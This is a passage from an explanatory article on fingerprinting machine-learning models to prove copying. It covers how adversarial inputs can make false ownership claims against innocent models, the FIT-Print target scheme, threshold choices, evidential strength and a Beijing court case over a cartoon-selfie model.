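- The commitment fits the material that the accuser submitted.
- The accuser's timestamp is earlier than the suspect's, if the suspect has one.

T is the decision threshold. The judge needs only query access to the suspect model. The timestamp stops an accuser from studying a competitor's model and then tailoring inputs to it. Most published schemes don't require a timestamp, but Liu and colleagues added one to test false claims under the conditions least favourable to a dishonest accuser.

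### Why conferrable examples are exposed

Conferrable examples are specific to one model only if the owner has discarded pictures that also fool independent models, and only the accuser knows whether anyone did so. The judge sees only the pictures, the labels and the two models' answers, so when both models label a picture of a cat "dog", the judge can't tell whether the accuser tried to exclude shared errors.

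Without that exclusion, the pictures are ordinary transferable adversarial examples. A timestamp does not help much against them, because a picture that fools many of today's models will probably also fool a model trained next year for the same task. The accuser does not need to know anything about that future model, although Liu and colleagues assume the accuser has access to data similar to its training data. They conclude that preventing false claims is as hard as preventing transferable adversarial examples, which nobody has managed to do.

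Fingerprints that don't count errors have a similar weakness. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods that compare patterns in models' outputs, using unusually easy pictures that any competent model classifies correctly and with high confidence, so that unrelated models looked alike. For ModelDiff on dog-breed classifiers, the average distance between the source model and independent models fell from 0.131 to 0.093. Actual copies had an average distance of 0.108, so the independent models now measured as closer to the source than the copies.

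*SELF* (2025) reports a false claim made with HuRef, a fingerprint for language models that depends on chosen input text as well as on the weights. Crafted text made Qwen1.5-7B appear related to Llama2-7B, although the two models are unrelated. The fingerprint proposed in *SELF* uses only the weights, so an accuser has no inputs to manipulate, but the judge needs the suspect model's weights.

### Where the judge sets the threshold

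The judge has to fix T before any claim arrives and apply it to everyone. To find a value, the judge trains a source model and tests a fingerprint of it as an honest owner would. Liu and colleagues consider three rules:

- The independent threshold is the highest agreement rate among several independent models. It is low, so a thief has trouble getting below it, but an innocent model can exceed it by bad luck.
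- The extracted threshold is the lowest agreement rate among several models derived from the source model. It is high, which protects innocent developers, but a thief who alters a copy a little more than the judge did may escape.
- The mixed threshold averages the results for both groups and divides the risk between owner and suspect.

For conferrable examples on CIFAR-10, the independent threshold was 28%, the extracted threshold 87% and the mixed threshold 57.5%. A suspect that matches on 60% of the inputs would therefore be judged a copy under the independent and mixed thresholds, but not under the extracted one. The 87% comes from fine-tuned copies of the source model, which stay very close to it. In the original experiments by Lukas and colleagues, retrained copies matched on an average of 85% of the inputs at the smallest perturbation limit, so a judge who used the extracted threshold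 could miss many of them. Liu and colleagues consider the mixed threshold the most sensible in practice.

### False claims that succeeded

The researchers then acted as the dishonest accuser, using sets of 100 inputs. They tested models for CIFAR-10, for ten classes from ImageNet and for face attributes. They changed no pixel by more than 16 brightness levels, so a person could still easily recognise the pictures. The table gives the results for the conferrable scheme, with each agreement rate averaged over five runs.

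| Innocent suspect | Independent threshold | Mixed threshold | Extracted threshold | Agreement with the accuser's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, different architecture and data | 28% | 57.5% | 87% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-10, same architecture, different data | 28% | 57.5% | 87% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10, different architecture, same data | 28% | 57.5% | 87% | 99.0% |
| ImageNet, different architecture and data | 14% | 30% | 46% | 72.6% |
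| ImageNet, same architecture, different data | 14% | 30% | 46% | 93.7% |
| ImageNet, different architecture, same data | 14% | 30% | 46% | 84.6% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 21% | 28.5% | 36% | 68.4% |

Every innocent model exceeded even the extracted threshold. To clear all three CIFAR-10 suspects, the judge would have to set T at 99% or higher, and hardly any disguised copies would reach that. So no threshold can solve the problem as long as the accuser supplies the inputs.

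Rekognition is Amazon's commercial service for analysing images, and the researchers knew neither its architecture nor its training data. The result is less striking than it looks, because the face task had only two labels, so any mistake by Rekognition automatically matched the accuser's wrong label. The 68.4% just means that Rekognition misjudged about 68 of the 100 pictures. The test would still have wrongly identified Rekognition as a copy. Requiring the same wrong answer does not protect an innocent model in a task with two labels.

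The accuser does not need a highly accurate model either. On CIFAR-10, false claims made with a 75.0% accurate model passed the mixed threshold of every scheme against a suspect with 86.3% accuracy. With an 80% accurate model, they still did not pass the extracted threshold of the conferrable scheme. The experiments covered few suspects and did not test whether false claims work against a model trained on rare or private data, which an accuser could not easily imitate.

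### Taking the choice of inputs away from the accuser

One remedy is for the judge to train new independent models and run the accuser's fingerprint on them. If the test flags these too, the judge throws out the claim. A handful of models would be enough to expose a fingerprint that innocent models match on more than 90% of inputs, far fewer than are needed to measure an honest fingerprint's small false-alarm rate. Liu and colleagues warn that an accuser who can bring many claims could learn how the judge's models behave and work around them. They suggest limiting the number of claims or charging for them.

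This check depends on the timestamp. Without one, an accuser can make inputs that fool a single existing model and no others. Those inputs would not fool any of the judge's new models, so the fraudulent fingerprint would look specific to the accused model. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a timestamped commitment, so models already in use lack this protection.

The judge can also make the fingerprint. The owner then timestamps only the source model, and the judge generates the inputs if a dispute arises. This suits fingerprints better than watermarks, which an owner has to add before releasing the model. The judge would need the source model's weights, though, and would have to train dozens of networks to make conferrable examples. In *iSeal* (2025), a scheme for language models, the judge also assigns the queries and expected answers, but the owner has to embed a secret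 fingerprint during training. The fingerprints discussed here don't require that step.

In principle, the accuser could instead prove cryptographically that they followed the prescribed method. The proof would have to cover the source model's training, because a dishonest accuser could otherwise manipulate the model itself. Liu and colleagues think this would take far too much computation.

Developers can also protect themselves with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it reduced an innocent model's agreement with a false claim from 94.3% to 32.5%, well below the mixed threshold. But it places a considerable burden on innocent developers, because it lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1% and takes 3 to 30 times as long as standard training.

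### *FIT-Print* and a target fixed in advance

If any shared error counts as evidence of copying, an accuser has many ways to implicate an innocent model. *FIT-Print* reduces them by requiring the errors to match a target chosen by the developer. The target is 256 bits long and could be, for example, a logo drawn on a 16 by 16 grid of black and white squares. The developer adjusts a set of test pictures until the source model's outputs reproduce the target, then registers the model, pictures and target with a trusted third party. A suspect model counts as a copy only if its outputs also reproduce the target.

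There are two versions, which read the bits in different ways. FIT-ModelDiff uses one original picture and one altered version for each bit. It computes the cosine similarity sᵢ between the model's outputs for the two and subtracts a constant:

vᵢ = sᵢ − cos(π/8) ≈ sᵢ − 0.924.

The bit is +1 if vᵢ is zero or positive and −1 if it is negative. An alteration that hardly changes the output (a similarity of 0.98) gives +1, while one that lowers the similarity to 0.60 gives −1. FIT-LIME divides a picture into 256 regions, hides random selections of them and measures how uncertain the model becomes. A linear regression then gives each region a score, whose sign is the bit.

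For a target with bits Fᵢ, the developer minimises

L = Σᵢ max(0, ε − vᵢFᵢ),

together with a term that keeps the alterations small. Each part of the sum is zero once vᵢ has the right sign by a margin of at least ε, which is 0.01 in the experiments. The developer runs the optimisation on several modified copies of the source model as well, so that the pattern survives changes to the weights.

The verifier counts the suspect's wrong bits and divides by 256. A result below 0.316, meaning at most 80 wrong bits, counts as a match. Shao and colleagues derive this limit by treating the bits of an unrelated model as coin flips. The chance of getting no more than 80 wrong is then

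Σ (from d = 0 to 80) C(256, d) / 2²⁵⁶ ≤ 10⁻⁹,

where C(256, d) is the number of ways to choose which d bits are wrong.

In the main test, both versions recognised all 48 copies of four source models, including copies made by extraction and transfer learning, and flagged no independent model in 144 comparisons. IPGuard flagged the independent model in 30.6% of the same comparisons. The 144 comparisons involved only 48 networks, because the copies of each source model served as the independent models for the other three. In two-thirds of the comparisons, the two networks descended from source models for different tasks, one for flowers and the other for dogs. Comparing two competitors' models with the same task and similar data would be a harder test.

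Shao and colleagues also attacked their own method by optimising the pictures to produce the target on independent models as well. The error rates on independent models hardly changed and all stayed above the limit. This is encouraging, since forcing a chosen pattern on unknown models should be harder than finding errors they happen to share. But the method's designers tested only one kind of attack, and they acknowledge that they have no formal proof of resistance.

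The figure of one in a billion is not such a proof, because it assumes that each bit from an innocent model is right or wrong like a coin flip. An accuser optimises the pictures towards the target, and a picture that pushes one network's output in some direction may push another's the same way. When suspects returned only their top label, independent models had an average error rate of 0.369 with FIT-ModelDiff, or about 94 wrong bits, where coin flips would give 128. If each bit were wrong with a probability of 0.369, independently of the others, about 3.5% of innocent models would fall below the limit. None of the models in the test did, but the margin is much narrower than the one-in-a-billion figure suggests. With full outputs, the average error rate for independent models was slightly above one half for both versions.

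The method also needs a registry, and none exists yet. Shao and colleagues suggest that intellectual property offices or AI regulators could run one. If the registry is public, a thief can look up the target and train the copy to stop producing it. When they tested this attack, the error rate for FIT-ModelDiff rose from 0.047 to 0.149, which still counts as a match. The registry should probably also restrict which targets applicants can choose, because they could otherwise pick one that unrelated models tend to produce anyway.

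### What a match can support in a dispute

The strength of a match as evidence is a ratio:

strength = P(match if derived) / P(match if independent).

A test that catches 54% of copies and wrongly flags 5% of independent models, roughly the level estimated earlier for *IrisFP* on CIFAR-10, is about 11 times as likely to match a copy as an independent model. If one in ten suspects in similar disputes is a copy, a match raises the probability that a suspect is a copy from 10% to about 55%, which justifies a closer look but not a verdict. If a dishonest accuser chose the inputs, copies and innocent models both match nearly always, so a match is worthless as evidence. A judge therefore needs to know who made the fingerprint, when they made it, and how it performs on models the accuser has never seen.

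Even a sound match does not prove wrongdoing. Both models may come from the same public network, the accuser's model may be the copy, or the suspect model's owner may have had a licence. Timestamps help to establish which model came first, while access logs, contracts and training records are relevant to the other questions. In *DistDNA*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) say that similar responses are not enough to support a claim of copied weights, which also needs evidence such as documents or a comparison of the parameters. They also call for calibrated uncertainty and a way for the accused to contest the finding.

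Their own method, which compares a language model's answers with those of known models and picks the closest, shows why. With a distance limit set to accept 95% of known models, it also accepted 82% to 84% of the tests on models outside its reference collection, and so misidentified them. Adding a trained filter with a stricter limit reduced this to about 18%, but this setup also rejected about 15% of the tests on known models. These tests concern identifying a model rather than proving descent, but a court told only that a model was the "closest match" could be misled in the same way.

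No court or regulator appears to have relied on an adversarial fingerprint. The closest documented case is from China and concerns a feature that turns selfies into cartoon characters. Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, introduced the feature in June 2020, and the app B612 launched a similar one seven weeks later. According to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025), the court ruled on appeal in March 2025 that B612's operator, Yiruike, had used the architecture and parameters of Douyin's model without permission. The court based its ruling on unfair competition law rather than copyright.

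*科技法治典型案例集*, a 2026 casebook from 中共北京市委全面依法治市委员会办公室, the Beijing office for law-based governance, describes a dispute between Douyin and Yiruike over a cartoon model. Technical experts found that the two models' cartoons had the same style, similar details and similar flaws, though nobody had crafted inputs to provoke the flaws. They also found that the models had nearly identical structures and convolutional-layer data. Yiruike could have had access to Douyin's feature. It said that a contractor had developed the model independently, but it produced no valid records of the development. The court awarded Douyin 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs.

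Like the visible flaws in that case, a fingerprint match could give a court reason to order an inspection of the weights and to ask the defendant for its training records. An innocent developer who has kept such records can then answer the accusation, even if the fingerprint is fraudulent.
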